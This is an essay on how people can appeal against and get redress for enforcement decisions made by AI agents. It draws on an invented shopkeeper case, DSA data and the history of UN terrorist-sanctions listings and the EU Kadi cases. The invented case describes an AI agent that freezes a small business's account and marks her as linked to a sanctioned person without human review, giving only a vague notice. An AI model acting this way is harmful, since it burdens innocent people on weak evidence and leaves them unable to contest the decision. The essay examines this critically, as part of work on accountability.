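# Appeal and redress for enforcement decisions made by AI agents

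## What is an enforcement decision by an AI agent, and what are appeal and redress?

An enforcement decision imposes a burden on someone for a suspected breach of a rule. For example, a tax office issues a fine, a bank freezes an account, a website bans a user, a welfare agency sends a debt notice, or a company reports a customer to the police. Officials and employees once made nearly all such decisions, case by case. Software now makes many of them. Some of this software consists of AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools, such as a payment system or an email account, rather than only advising a person who acts.

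Some people subject to enforcement decisions have broken no rule. A person wrongly identified as a rule-breaker or target is called a false positive. An appeal is a person's request to have a decision about them reviewed and changed. Redress is broader and covers everything done to correct a wrongful decision, including reversing it, correcting the resulting records and paying compensation. How either could work when software decides millions of cases is an open problem. Governments and courts have spent two decades on a version of this problem with fewer cases and severe consequences, the lists of suspected terrorists whose assets states must freeze.

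### The shopkeeper

In an invented example, a woman runs a small spice and cookware shop and takes card payments through a firm whose AI agent monitors transactions and can freeze accounts. One Friday night, the agent checks her recent payments against published sanctions lists. She has paid three invoices to a wholesaler whose contact person has the same name and birth year as a man sanctioned for financing terrorism. The agent freezes her account, which holds £14,200, marks her customer record "linked to sanctioned person", and emails her to say that the firm restricted her account after a security review. On Saturday morning her terminal declines every card, and her rent is due on Monday. The wholesaler's contact is not the sanctioned man, and nobody at the firm has looked at the case.

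The agent did two things here that are easy to confuse. The freeze is an enforcement decision. The mark on her record is a designation, a formal finding that a person or organisation belongs to a forbidden or suspect category, which leads to restrictions. If the firm lifts the freeze but leaves the mark, the agent may well freeze her again next month, and any other company that buys the firm's risk data will keep treating her as suspect.

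She can appeal. While the appeal is pending, she might ask for interim relief, a temporary easing of the measure, such as the release of enough money for the rent. Full redress would also mean removing the mark, telling whoever received it, and perhaps compensating her for the lost weekend. Whether she gets any of this depends on contestability, the degree to which an affected person can challenge a decision and get it changed. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which came out of a workshop of officials, technologists and lawyers, defines contestability as a right to know why a government decision is being made and to have an opportunity to challenge it. Treating it instead as a matter of degree makes it possible to compare systems. The shopkeeper's position is poor because the email never mentions the wholesaler and she has no way to guess that he is the problem.

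The systems engineers have built so far typically leave people in her position. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a review of technical and governance work on AI agents, found only two items that clearly described recovery or rollback, and only one that clearly provided for contestation, which came from general design research and not from a working agent. Retrying a failed task is common, but retrying does not recall an email or restore a cancelled booking. Recourse is most lacking for people who did not set the agent to work, because without notice and some identifier for the action, they cannot find the process they would need to contest.

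### Ranking, confirming and acting alone

*Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report for a body that advises US federal agencies on procedure, adopts a standard definition of AI as a machine-based system, with varying levels of autonomy, whose outputs include predictions, recommendations or decisions. This covers both software that produces a spreadsheet-like score and an agent that can impose a freeze itself. For someone who wants to appeal, it is more useful to know what a person did between the software's output and the resulting burden.

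AI systems are used in enforcement in three broad ways. A ranking tool helps staff choose which cases to open, and they then make their own inquiry. A confirmation system proposes a decision, which an employee approves or rejects. An agent that acts by itself imposes the burden, and a person reviews the case only if somebody complains.

Government agencies mostly say their tools rank cases. According to Karanicolas, the US Securities and Exchange Commission uses machine learning to pick out suspicious filings and possible insider trading, and the Environmental Protection Agency has experimented with software that selects facilities to inspect. A better-documented example is the *Universal Credit Advances Model* at the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). DWP lends new benefit claimants money before their first payment arrives, and the model scores requests for these advances for risk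 of fraud. Requests above a threshold go to staff. According to DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025), the employee sees no risk score and isn't told that the model made the referral, and the department mixes in a control group of other requests. These unusual precautions are meant to make the employee investigate instead of agreeing with the model. DWP told a parliamentary committee that over three years staff rejected about 7,000 requests the model had flagged as high-risk. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reported that the model was still in use in April 2026.

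When employees can see how a tool has ranked a case, they tend to confirm the ranking. An employee who opens a file headed "high risk" starts from the machine's answer. Karanicolas considers a "human in the loop" an unsatisfactory safeguard because human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful.

Banks are also adopting agents for this kind of work. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says that AI agents halve the time needed to research alerts about fraud, sanctions violations and money laundering, according to Crosman (2026), in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*. Faster research need not change who decides, but it does change what evidence the investigator sees firsthand. An investigator who receives a finished file with a conclusion in it is confirming that conclusion, whatever their job title. *Agentic AI and Banks*, from the trade publication PYMNTS, lists open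 questions about how much further banks will let agents go, including which actions an agent may start and which need human approval.

Online platforms already routinely make enforcement decisions without any person involved. The European Union's Digital Services Act obliges platforms to give affected users a statement of reasons, which explains the grounds for a decision in writing, and to file a copy in a public database. The restrictions that platforms can report there include suspended accounts and stopped payments. The European Commission's *API and Schema* requires platforms to label each decision as fully automated, partially automated or not automated, and a separate field records whether software detected the problem. In the six months to early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* received 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms, and 43% of them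 covered fully automated decisions, or about nine million a day.

The figure greatly overstates how many decisions affect people like the shopkeeper. Maynard, who has analysed the filings, reports that the large majority come from Google Shopping, and that nearly all of those are product listings removed as out of scope for the marketplace. Even if nine in ten entries were of that kind, about 380 million others would remain for the half-year. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of 439 million statements from eight very large platforms, also found that the platforms enforced the vast majority automatically, so Google Shopping's volume alone does not explain the automated share. In these filings, "automated" can mean either a simple filter or an AI agent.

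AI companies enforce their rules against their own customers, often using their own models. Anthropic uses versions of its Claude models, adapted to spot particular violations, for detection and enforcement, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records that the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans from January to June 2026. It also sent 15,079 child-safety reports to the US clearing house for such reports, and 2,018 of them were based on a classifier's judgement of images that matched no known file.

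Anthropic's totals do not separate bans that an employee confirmed from bans that nobody saw. The volume of bans does not rule out human review, since about 130 people working eight hours a day, every day, could have spent one minute on each ban, though a minute may be too short for a useful review. The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that are reversed, is about 11%. These totals do not show what share of all bans were wrong, because only about 3.5 appeals came in for every hundred bans. Some users who did not appeal were surely guilty, but others may have given up or never found the appeal form, which Anthropic says they reach by logging in with the banned account.

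A decision can be automated even when people take part in the process. In Australia, officers recorded that job seekers had missed their obligations, and a government computer system then immediately cancelled their income support, although a 2022 law required somebody to consider each person's circumstances first. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found the cancellations unlawful. They affected 964 people before officials paused them. The system used conventional software rather than an AI agent, but the example is relevant because staff worked on every case and still nobody made the decision the law required. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* reports that the government has since set aside money for compensation, a form of redress that reversing the cancellations alone would not have provided.

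Agents may eventually have more discretion than any of these systems. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) suggests, partly as speculation, that they could watch traffic cameras and issue citations, and in time choose which laws to enforce and against whom. An appeal against the choice of whom to cite would be strange to write, because the driver might have been speeding and still want to know why the agent singled her out.

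### What due process asks for

Due process is the legal term for the minimum standard of fair treatment by an authority. What it requires varies by country and by what is at stake, but five elements recur: notice, reasons, a hearing, an impartial decider and a remedy.

Notice means the person learns of the decision in time to do something about it. The US Supreme Court's classic formula, which Lawfare quotes, requires "notice reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances, to apprise interested parties" and give them a chance to object. The shopkeeper's email informs her that something has happened but doesn't meet the other requirements.

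If she is given reasons, she knows what to object to. Giving reasons also disciplines the decision-maker, because a reviewer can test a written ground. High-volume agencies have long been bad at giving reasons. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes notices full of boilerplate and obscure regulatory criteria, which may meet the legal minimum without helping the reader understand the decision. It argues that AI could help by writing each person an explanation, at little cost, of what was missing from their case. That seems right about the cost, but an agent can also write a fluent explanation that has little to do with why it acted, and the recipient would find it hard to tell.

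A hearing is a chance to give one's side. It need not take place in a courtroom, and a letter with documents attached may be enough, but the new material must be able to affect the decision. Lawfare recommends that people be free to raise any factor relevant to the legal standard, including factors the automated process never considered. This is especially important for the shopkeeper because her best evidence is a copy of the wholesaler's passport, which a name-matching score doesn't take into account.

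Whoever decides an appeal should have no stake in the original decision and should be able to see what it was based on. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes that private companies keep a structurally separate appeal unit, with an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator above it, and that reviewers have a right of access to the record which the company cannot waive. It warns that the public will learn to see process as a performance if appeals lack such powers. Finally, a remedy is the power to change the outcome. A reviewer who can only recommend that the payment firm reconsider the shopkeeper's case does not have that power.

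In the United States, constitutional due process binds governments, not payment firms, so the shopkeeper's claims against the firm would rest on her contract and on whatever consumer, financial and data-protection law applies where she lives. The five elements are still a fair test of how the firm treated her. Failing one undermines others, because she cannot prepare for a hearing without reasons, and a hearing is useless if the person conducting it cannot see the record.

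### Why the burden sometimes comes first

A bank often has to freeze an account before holding a hearing, even though fairness would seem to require the hearing first, because a customer who learns that the bank may freeze her account can empty it. Other measures come before a hearing because harm would continue during the wait, as when a hijacked account is sending out malicious links. Some come first only because there are many cases and hearings cost money, which is a weaker reason.

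American courts weigh three things when deciding what procedures the government must provide, following *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976): the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the existing procedure together with the probable value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. In that case, the Supreme Court let the government stop a man's disability benefits before a full hearing, partly because the benefits did not depend on financial need and he would receive back payment if he won. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, which people needed to buy food.

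Under that test, the shopkeeper has a good case for a quick check before the freeze. Her livelihood is at stake, name-matching is error-prone, and comparing one more identifying detail would take minutes. The firm has a serious counterargument, because it may have broken sanctions law if the match is real and the money leaves, whereas a mistaken freeze loses it one small customer. The firm therefore has an incentive to freeze accounts on weak evidence. But the argument from urgency weakens once the freeze is in place. By Saturday morning the £14,200 cannot be moved, and the risk of losing it then justifies holding the money only for as long as a prompt hearing takes.

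### Why compare this with terrorist sanctions

Terrorist sanctions test the same argument much more severely. The best-known sanctions list is the UN Security Council's 1267 list of people and groups tied to Al-Qaida and ISIL, named after a 1999 resolution. Adding a name to the list, known as listing, resembles the shopkeeper's freeze in the respects that matter most for an appeal. It takes effect at once, because a delay would make the freeze useless, and the person gets no hearing beforehand. The evidence may come from intelligence services that will not show it to the person, much as a payment firm will not reveal how its detection works for fear of teaching criminals to evade it.

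Other institutions copy the result. States carry a UN listing into their own law, and banks load the names into their screening software, usually with no way to check the grounds for the listing. The payment firm's mark on the shopkeeper reaches her own bank in a similar way if the bank buys the firm's risk data. Each recipient treats the entry as someone else's finding, so it tends to respond to an appeal by saying that the decision was made elsewhere.

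The comparison is limited by differences in scale and in who makes the decisions. The 1267 list has held a few hundred names at a time, and governments chose each one. A large platform can restrict that many accounts in a minute. But the sanctions record is useful partly because the list is small, which gave judges and officials time to argue publicly and at length over individual cases and what a listed person is owed.

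## How were people put on terrorist-sanctions lists without a hearing?

The 1267 list grew out of sanctions against a government. In October 1999, a year after Al-Qaida bombed two US embassies in East Africa, the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1267. The Taliban were sheltering Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan, so the resolution required every country to freeze their money and turn away their aircraft. Resolutions of this kind bind all UN members. A committee made up of the Council's fifteen member states ran the sanctions. In December 2000 the Council told the committee to list people and groups associated with bin Laden, and in January 2002 it added a travel ban and dropped the sanctions' expiry date. By then the committee was already listing people in Europe.

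Unlike a government, which has ambassadors, an accountant in Stockholm who is put under sanctions has nobody to argue his case at the UN. The committee nevertheless kept working as diplomats do, in closed meetings and by consensus.

### From a proposal to a freeze

A listing began when a government sent the committee a name. Under the UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2006), the chair then circulated the proposal to all members, who had five working days to object, or fewer if the chair considered the case urgent. If nobody objected, the name went on the list. The limit was only 48 hours for a request made in March 2005, according to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Communication No. 1472/2006* (2008), a ruling by independent experts on a complaint against Belgium.

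Under this no-objection procedure, committee members did not have to vote or confirm that they had read the file. Diplomats from a small country, with no intelligence of their own on the person, had little basis for objecting and some reason to avoid a quarrel with the government that had proposed the name. The committee received a finished conclusion, and only a member who wanted to reject it had to do any work. The confirmation systems some agencies now use with AI work in much the same way.

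When the UN added someone to its list, it immediately informed all member states and encouraged them to pass the name to banks, airports, border posts and charities. Every state had to freeze the person's assets, stop anyone on its territory from giving them money, and refuse them entry or transit. Governments had no discretion over whom to sanction. In 2007, Switzerland's highest court held that the Swiss government could not take a name off its own list while the name remained on the UN's. That dispute later became the European Court of Human Rights case *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012).

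### What evidence the committee saw

The committee asked whether a person was "associated with" Al-Qaida, bin Laden or the Taliban. It did not require a criminal charge or conviction, because the Council regarded the sanctions as preventive. According to the Federal Court of Canada's *Abdelrazik v. Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2009), the definition of "associated with" covered financing or planning their activities, supplying them with arms, recruiting for them, and "otherwise supporting" them or any affiliate. The committee's guidelines set no standard of proof, so members could apply different standards without knowing it.

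From 2005, the government proposing a listing (the "designating state") had to supply a statement of case. Under the 2006 guidelines, the statement was supposed to contain specific findings, the type of evidence behind them, and whatever documents the government could share. A government could therefore tell the committee that its case rested on intelligence without showing it. The government also decided which parts of the statement the committee could release to other states or the public. The listed person saw only what the government was willing to make public, which in the early years was usually nothing.

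### Why nobody got a warning

Governments refused to give notice before a listing because the person could move their money first, which is also why banks give no notice before a freeze. Listings are more difficult, because banks in several countries may have to block accounts at about the same time. This is a good reason to withhold notice for the first day or so.

Two weeks after listing someone, UN staff wrote to the person's country of residence or citizenship, if they knew it, and reminded officials there to tell the person about the listing "to the extent possible". Banks could have had the person's name throughout those two weeks.

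Governments also sometimes removed the element of surprise themselves. The US Treasury publicly designated Abousfian Abdelrazik, a Canadian citizen then in Sudan, eleven days before the UN committee listed him in July 2006. That gave him time to move any money he had outside the United States. Secrecy was no longer needed when the committee acted, but the committee still gave him no chance to reply.

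### Why names stayed on

Until the end of 2006, a listed person could not apply to the committee himself. He had to persuade the government of the country where he lived or held citizenship to take up his case. That government was expected to consult the state that had proposed his listing, and try to win its support, before going to the committee. Removal needed consensus, so any one of the committee's fifteen member governments could keep him on the list.

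Consensus also meant that any one government could have blocked his listing. But the rules favoured keeping existing entries. When the committee reviewed an old entry, the listing renewed automatically unless members agreed to remove it. An objection from an elected member lapsed when that country left the Council, normally after two years, but the five permanent members could maintain theirs indefinitely. According to a study for the UN's legal office, quoted by the Federal Court of Canada, no rule obliged the committee to remove anyone, whatever conditions the person met.

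Even the designating state could not always undo a listing. In 2007 the United States wanted to remove Abdul Hakim Monib, a former Taliban minister who had changed sides and governed an Afghan province alongside American troops. Russia blocked the request, and he stayed on the list until January 2010. The Council can override the committee by passing a resolution, which doesn't need unanimity, but few listed people are in a position to get one. It passed one in November 2025 to remove Ahmed al-Sharaa, a former rebel commander who had become Syria's president, as Uppsala University's *Al-Qaida list* records.

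Some people never learned why they were put on the list or why they were taken off it. In November 2001 the committee listed three Somali-born Swedes connected with al Barakaat, a network that Somalis abroad used to send money home. Sweden froze their accounts and then sought a review despite US objections, as Zagaris reported in *Swedish Government Requests Review of 3 Somali Swedes on U.S. Terrorist List* (2002). One of the men, Ahmed Yusuf, came off the list in August 2006. He told Reuters, in a report carried by Oneindia (2006), that he didn't know why the Americans had listed or removed him. "Even my lawyers don't know," he said. He got his money back, but he had no finding in his favour to show to a bank or employer that knew he had been listed.

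### Youssef Nada

Youssef Nada, an Italian and Egyptian businessman, lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of about 1.6 square kilometres. Swiss territory surrounds it on land, and Lake Lugano separates it from the rest of Italy. The committee listed him in November 2001, two days after the US president froze the assets of a bank he chaired.

For nearly two years Nada could still cross into Switzerland on a special permit. UN monitors then noticed that he was moving about fairly freely and criticised it, and in October 2003 the local canton revoked the permit. In March 2004 he asked to enter Switzerland for medical treatment and to see his lawyers. Officials refused within three days. Nada, who had one working kidney, said he also missed an operation on a broken hand. The Swiss court later said his situation amounted to house arrest.

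Swiss prosecutors had investigated him since October 2001. They found the accusations unsubstantiated and closed the case in May 2005, and he asked Switzerland to lift the sanctions. The government replied that it could not delete a name that was on the UN list, and could not ask the UN to delete it because he was neither a Swiss citizen nor a Swiss resident. Italy was able to ask, and did so in July 2008 after dropping its own case against him, but the committee refused ten days later.

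Swiss officials later offered Nada passes to leave the enclave for a day or two, which he did not use, but these would hardly have made up for years of confinement there. In 2008 an Egyptian military court sentenced him in his absence for funding the Muslim Brotherhood, which is a different organisation from Al-Qaida. He said nobody had told him about the proceedings. The United States asked for his removal from the list in July 2009, and the committee delisted him that September without explanation, more than four years after the Swiss prosecutors had finished.

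### Nabil Sayadi and Patricia Vinck

Nabil Sayadi and Patricia Vinck, a Belgian couple, were the director and secretary of a charity that Belgium believed was the European branch of the American Global Relief Foundation. The UN committee listed the foundation in October 2002. Four weeks later, only eleven weeks into its criminal investigation of the couple, Belgium sent their names to the committee, which listed them in January 2003.

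They had four children, and the freeze covered all their assets. Their bank kept charging fees on accounts they could not use. Sayadi lost his job and had to go to a labour tribunal to get unemployment benefit. He could not accept a job offer from the Red Crescent in Qatar because neither of them could leave Belgium. A public website listed their personal details under the name of Al-Qaida, and they repeatedly had to ask newspapers to print their side.

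The couple did get a hearing in a Belgian court, and they won. In February 2005 the court ordered the government to request their removal from the list or pay €250 for each day of delay. The government complied at once, but members of the UN committee objected within the 48-hour limit. A judge dismissed the criminal case that December. Belgium requested their removal again in 2006, but they were still on the list in October 2008. The court had authority over Belgium, which had proposed the listing, but not over the states that were keeping it in place. The committee removed the couple in July 2009.

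The UN Human Rights Committee found that Belgium had violated their freedom of movement and unlawfully damaged their reputation, partly because it submitted their names so early. Other countries where the foundation had offices had not submitted the names of its employees there. Whether people with similar roles in the same charity were listed seems to have depended on how keen each government was to report them.

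Several members disagreed. Ivan Shearer argued that Belgium could not reasonably have waited for an investigation that lasted over three years, because the danger was presumed to be serious and imminent. Ruth Wedgwood, who thought the complaint was really against the Security Council, pointed out that the sanctions protected the right to life and that the couple had never applied for the release of money for living expenses. Shearer's argument is convincing for the winter of 2002, when doing nothing might have led to an attack, but it is a poor reason for keeping the couple on the list after the investigation ended without a charge in December 2005.

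### Abousfian Abdelrazik

Abdelrazik came to Canada as a refugee from Sudan and became a citizen in 1995. In Montreal he knew Ahmed Ressam, who was later convicted of plotting to bomb Los Angeles airport, and he testified for the prosecution at Ressam's trial. He went back to Sudan in 2003 to visit his sick mother. Sudanese officials detained him twice, for about twenty months in all, and he says they tortured him. The US designated him on the day of his second release, although Sudan's justice ministry had cleared him of links to Al-Qaida a year earlier.

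In late 2007 Canada's police and its intelligence service both reported that they had no current, substantial information against him, and Canada forwarded his request for removal. The committee refused the request in December without giving reasons. Fearing another arrest, he moved into the Canadian embassy in Khartoum in April 2008 and was still living there in June 2009, while his children were in Montreal. The committee had allowed Canada to give him up to $400 a month in kind and to lend him $100.

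Canada told the court that the UN listing prevented him from coming home. But under the express terms of the travel ban, no state had to refuse entry to its own nationals. Canada was applying the sanctions more strictly than the Council had asked, much as Swiss officials did after the monitors complained about Nada. Officials risk criticism from the UN if they are too lenient with a listed person, but if they are too strict, the listed person suffers the consequences.

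Justice Zinn of the Federal Court of Canada ordered the government to bring Abdelrazik back, and wrote of the UN committee, "The accuser is also the judge." He also saw a problem with the application rules, which called for a petitioner to explain why he "no longer" met the criteria for listing. Abdelrazik maintained that he never had. Since nobody had told him the grounds for his listing, he would have had to prove that he had no links to Al-Qaida at all. If he applied again without new information, the committee would return his request without considering it. He flew home that month but remained on the list.

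### Reforms before the Ombudsperson

Switzerland, Sweden and Germany began pressing for fairer procedures in 2005. In December 2006 the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1730, which created a "focal point", a UN office that listed people could write to directly. Two months later, the Council's Al-Qaida and Taliban sanctions committee rewrote its delisting rules to match (United Nations, *Security Council Al-Qaida, Taliban Sanctions Committee Revises Guidelines*, 2007).

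The focal point forwarded each request to the designating state and to the person's countries of citizenship and residence. If none of them responded, the request went to the committee's members, and it failed if no member recommended removal within a month. Names had been added to the list in the first place when no member objected. The focal point did not investigate requests or give its own view of them. Nada wrote to it in April 2007, soon after it opened, and was refused nearly seven months later. It cited confidentiality and would not tell him which country had listed him or why. After further letters, it disclosed that a state it could not name had opposed his request.

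The Security Council improved notice and reasons more than the decision itself. Resolution 1735, also from December 2006, strengthened the arrangements for notifying people. Resolution 1822, adopted in June 2008, directed the committee to publish a summary of its reasons for every name, including those already listed, and asked states to pass the reasons on to the person concerned. This helped, because someone accused of running a particular company in a particular year can produce records to show that he didn't. But the summaries gave the allegations without the evidence, and the committee was slow to publish them. A year after the resolution, it had still published nothing about Abdelrazik.

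Resolution 1822 also ordered a review of all 488 names then on the list, to be finished within two years. The review led to 45 removals, about one name in eleven, including some people who had died. That number is a poor measure of how many listings were mistaken, because the reviewers were the same fifteen governments and each could still block a removal.

Even after these changes, no one independent examined a listed person's case. In December 2009, after European judges had ruled for the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi, the Council created the Ombudsperson to examine cases independently, but only for the 1267 list.

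### People on the UN's other lists

The UN keeps separate sanctions lists for several conflicts and countries, and people on those lists can still apply only to the focal point. Which list a person is on can depend on past administrative changes. In June 2011 the Council moved the Taliban to a separate list, and the people it moved lost access to the Ombudsperson, who had been in office for about a year.

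Resolution 2744, adopted in July 2024, expanded the focal point's role beyond forwarding letters. It can now deal directly with applicants, gather information from governments and UN bodies, and present its findings to the relevant committee. Applicants therefore have a better chance of getting their answers to the allegations to the people who decide. But the committees still decide by consensus, so any one of the fifteen members can keep a person on the list. The focal point lacks the Ombudsperson's power to recommend a removal that takes effect unless the committee unanimously rejects it or the Council intervenes.

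## What did the European courts require before a listing could stand?

Like the judges who heard Youssef Nada's and Abousfian Abdelrazik's cases, the courts of the European Union had no power over the UN's list, but they did have power over the EU's copy of it. EU countries carry out UN freezes under EU regulations, and EU courts can annul a regulation that breaches fundamental rights. A listed person could therefore challenge the EU's copy without challenging the UN's list.

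Two courts in Luxembourg decide these cases. They begin in the General Court, known until 2009 as the Court of First Instance, and either side can appeal to the Court of Justice. Yassin Kadi went through both courts twice.

### Kadi's first defeat

The UN committee listed Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on 17 October 2001 at the request of the United States, which had designated him five days earlier. Two days later the European Commission, the EU's executive, added his name to an EU regulation that froze his assets. He sued in December, arguing that nobody had heard his side, that he had no effective access to a court and that the freeze violated his right to property.

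The General Court dismissed Kadi's case in September 2005. As the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2013) recounts, the General Court reasoned that the Security Council had left the EU no latitude, so reviewing the regulation would mean reviewing the Security Council. It therefore tested the regulation only against *jus cogens*, the few rules of international law that no state or UN body may set aside, such as the ban on torture. It found no breach, and reasoned that leaving Kadi without a court to turn to would not be one either.

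### The OMPI judgment

In December 2006 the same court annulled a freeze on the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group usually known in EU law by its French initials, OMPI. This freeze came from a different list. Resolution 1373, which the UN Security Council adopted after the attacks of September 2001, orders states to freeze terrorists' assets but lets the states decide who the terrorists are. The EU Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, had itself chosen to list OMPI, so the judges saw no reason to defer to the UN.

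The EU Council had given OMPI no reasons and no opportunity to reply. At the hearing, the Council and the British government could not agree which national decisions the listing was based on. The court held that judges must check whether the evidence behind a listing is accurate, reliable and consistent, even when that evidence is secret.

For a time, a person's rights in the EU depended on whether the UN or the EU had chosen to list them. The distinction made legal sense, but both lists froze people's money in the same way. It also arguably gave less protection to the people who needed it more. A listing by the EU itself had to start with a decision by a national authority, which the person could usually challenge at home. As Kadi later argued, people on the UN list had no such earlier protection, and so had more need of a court.

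### Kadi I: no exemption for UN listings

The Court of Justice reversed the 2005 ruling on 3 September 2008 (Kadi I). It held that an international agreement cannot override the EU's constitutional principles, and that all EU acts must respect fundamental rights, including those that carry out Security Council resolutions. EU courts therefore had to provide "in principle the full review" of such acts.

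The judges accepted that the first freeze had to come as a surprise, so the EU did not have to warn Kadi or hear him beforehand. But it had to give him the grounds when it froze his assets or as soon as possible afterwards, and then listen to his answer. Nearly seven years later, it had given no evidence to him or to the court. The court annulled the regulation as far as it concerned Kadi and his fellow applicant, a foundation linked to the al Barakaat money-transfer network.

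The court kept Kadi's money frozen for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

### The relisting

On 21 October 2008 the UN committee released a summary of about a page giving its reasons for listing Kadi. The Commission forwarded it to him the next day and gave him until 10 November to comment. He replied with documents showing that Swiss, Turkish and Albanian authorities had decided not to pursue criminal investigations against him. He also disputed each allegation and asked to see the evidence.

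The Commission relisted him on 28 November and backdated the new measure to May 2002, so it covered the period of the listing that the court had just annulled. It answered his comments on 8 December, ten days after deciding. It could not have sent him the evidence, because the UN had given it only the summary.

Kadi sued again, and the General Court annulled the relisting in September 2010. It found that the Commission had respected his rights in a "purely formal and superficial" way. The Commission had invited comments, but it treated the UN committee's findings as binding and never seriously considered that he might be right. The Commission, the EU Council and the United Kingdom appealed. Thirteen other governments supported the appeals, and none supported Kadi.

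### Kadi II: the test step by step

The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals on 18 July 2013. Its judgment, known as Kadi II, contains the fullest statement of what the EU must do before a UN listing can stand in EU law.

The EU authority must first disclose the evidence it holds and relies on, including at least the UN committee's summary of reasons. The reasons must be "individual, specific and concrete", so that the person can decide whether a lawsuit is worthwhile and prepare one. The shopkeeper's email about a "security review" would not meet this standard.

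The timing of the hearing depends on whether the person is already listed. For a first listing, the authority can disclose its reasons and hear the person's comments just after the freeze. To keep someone on the list, it must do both before it decides, because the assets are already frozen and surprise is no longer needed.

The authority must then examine the person's answer "carefully and impartially". It need not respond to every point, but if the answer raises real doubt, the authority may have to ask the UN committee, and through it the designating state, for more information. The court imposed these duties to stop the Commission from routinely treating the listing as somebody else's finding.

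If the person sues, the judges check the procedure, the legal basis and whether the facts are true. A reason that is sufficient only in theory is not enough. The authority has the burden of proof, so the person does not have to "adduce evidence of the negative". The UN had applied the opposite rule to Abdelrazik.

The authority has to produce only enough of its file to support the reasons it relies on. The judges can ask for more, including confidential material. If the authority cannot or will not supply it, the judges decide on what they have, which may be only the summary, the person's answer and the authority's response. They disregard any reason that this material does not establish.

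The Court of Justice corrected the General Court on this point. The General Court had treated the failure to disclose the evidence as a breach of Kadi's rights in itself, but the Commission could not disclose evidence it did not have. The correction did not change the result, because the Commission could not win without that evidence.

### Evidence the person cannot see

Sometimes the authority says that showing its evidence to the person would endanger security or damage foreign relations. The judges can still require the authority to show them the evidence, and it cannot refuse on grounds of secrecy. They first decide whether the reasons for keeping it from the person are valid. If they are not, the authority may either disclose the evidence or defend the listing without it.

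If the grounds for secrecy are good, the judges look for a substitute for disclosure, such as a summary of the evidence. The authority may still use evidence the person has not seen, but the judges must consider how far the person's inability to answer it reduces its weight. For example, a payment record proves less if the payer might have had an invoice to explain the payment.

British courts often appoint a special advocate in such cases. This security-cleared lawyer sees the secret file and argues for the person, but generally cannot discuss the file with them afterwards. The Court of Justice did not require this and left EU judges to choose their own techniques.

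In a second OMPI case, the General Court had already held that the EU Council could not rely on material that a government would not show the court. After British courts forced the UK to lift its ban on the group, the Council relisted it in July 2008 based on a French investigation. France refused to show part of the file even to the judges. The court annulled the listing that December, less than five months after OMPI sued.

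### One good reason is enough

A listing stands if just one of its reasons is specific, proven and sufficient by itself, even if the others fail. The court based this rule on the preventive purpose of the measures. If a man did finance an attack, it would be odd to release his money because officials were wrong about his bank shares.

The rule gives officials an incentive to add allegations, because the listed person has to defeat every one to overturn the listing. There were five allegations in Kadi's case.

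| Allegation in the UN summary | Kadi's answer | The court's finding |
|---|---|---|
| He founded and directed the Muwafaq Foundation, which worked under Al-Qaida's predecessor and later joined Al-Qaida | It was a charity with no such links, and it had ceased operations by 1998 at the latest | Specific, but the Commission produced no evidence of the links |
| In 1992 he hired a man with ties to bin Laden to run its European offices | The man came recommended for humanitarian work, and Kadi had no reason to suspect him | Specific, and perhaps enough in 2002, but too old to justify a listing in 2008 |
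| A militant leader said in 1995 that the foundation had supported fighters in Bosnia | He did not know the man and had given no such support | Specific, but nothing showed whether the statement was accurate |
| He was a major shareholder in a Sarajevo bank where people may have planned an attack | Reports by auditors gave no sign that the bank funded terrorism | Specific, but without evidence of any such planning |
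| He owned Albanian firms that passed money to extremists | He called several of the allegations vague | Too vague, with no firms, dates or recipients named |

The General Court found the whole summary too vague. The Court of Justice disagreed about four of the five allegations. It said that reasons may express a suspicion, for example that someone "may have" done something, but the EU still had to show that the suspicion was justified.

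The Commission had argued that the militant's statement and the bank story each partly corroborated the claim that Kadi used his position for more than business. But nobody had substantiated either of them, so their agreement did not make them evidence.

The finding about the man hired in 1992 has remained important because it means that the grounds for a listing can expire. The authority needs a current reason to keep someone on the list, and its original reason for adding the name may no longer be enough.

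### The objection from the Security Council's authority

In its appeal against the 2010 judgment, the EU Council asked the Court of Justice to abandon Kadi I. The UN Charter gives the Security Council primary responsibility for peace and security, and obligations under the Charter prevail over those under other treaties. The EU Council argued that if regional courts could review the Security Council's listings, sanctions would no longer apply uniformly, and countries that belong to both the UN and the EU would face duties they could not reconcile. Uniformity matters in practice because a financier whose assets are frozen in most countries can use a country that has lifted the freeze.

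Kadi replied that the court was reviewing a European regulation, and that annulling it would not affect the resolution's validity or the Security Council's authority. The EU would only have to carry out resolutions in a way that respected its own basic principles. The court also saw no reason to reconsider its position.

The reply is good law, but it does little to help a government that must freeze a man's assets under the UN Charter and may not freeze them under EU law. The two duties still conflict, even though they have different sources. Governments never quite had to choose between them in Kadi's case, because the court kept the freeze in place for three months in 2008, and the UN committee took him off its list in October 2012, days before the final hearing.

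A better answer to the objection is that no other court could have examined the case against him at the UN. The Court of Justice noted that the UN's delisting procedures, even after reform, did not guarantee effective judicial protection. If the UN had set up an independent tribunal with access to the evidence, the argument for leaving these cases to the UN would have been much stronger.

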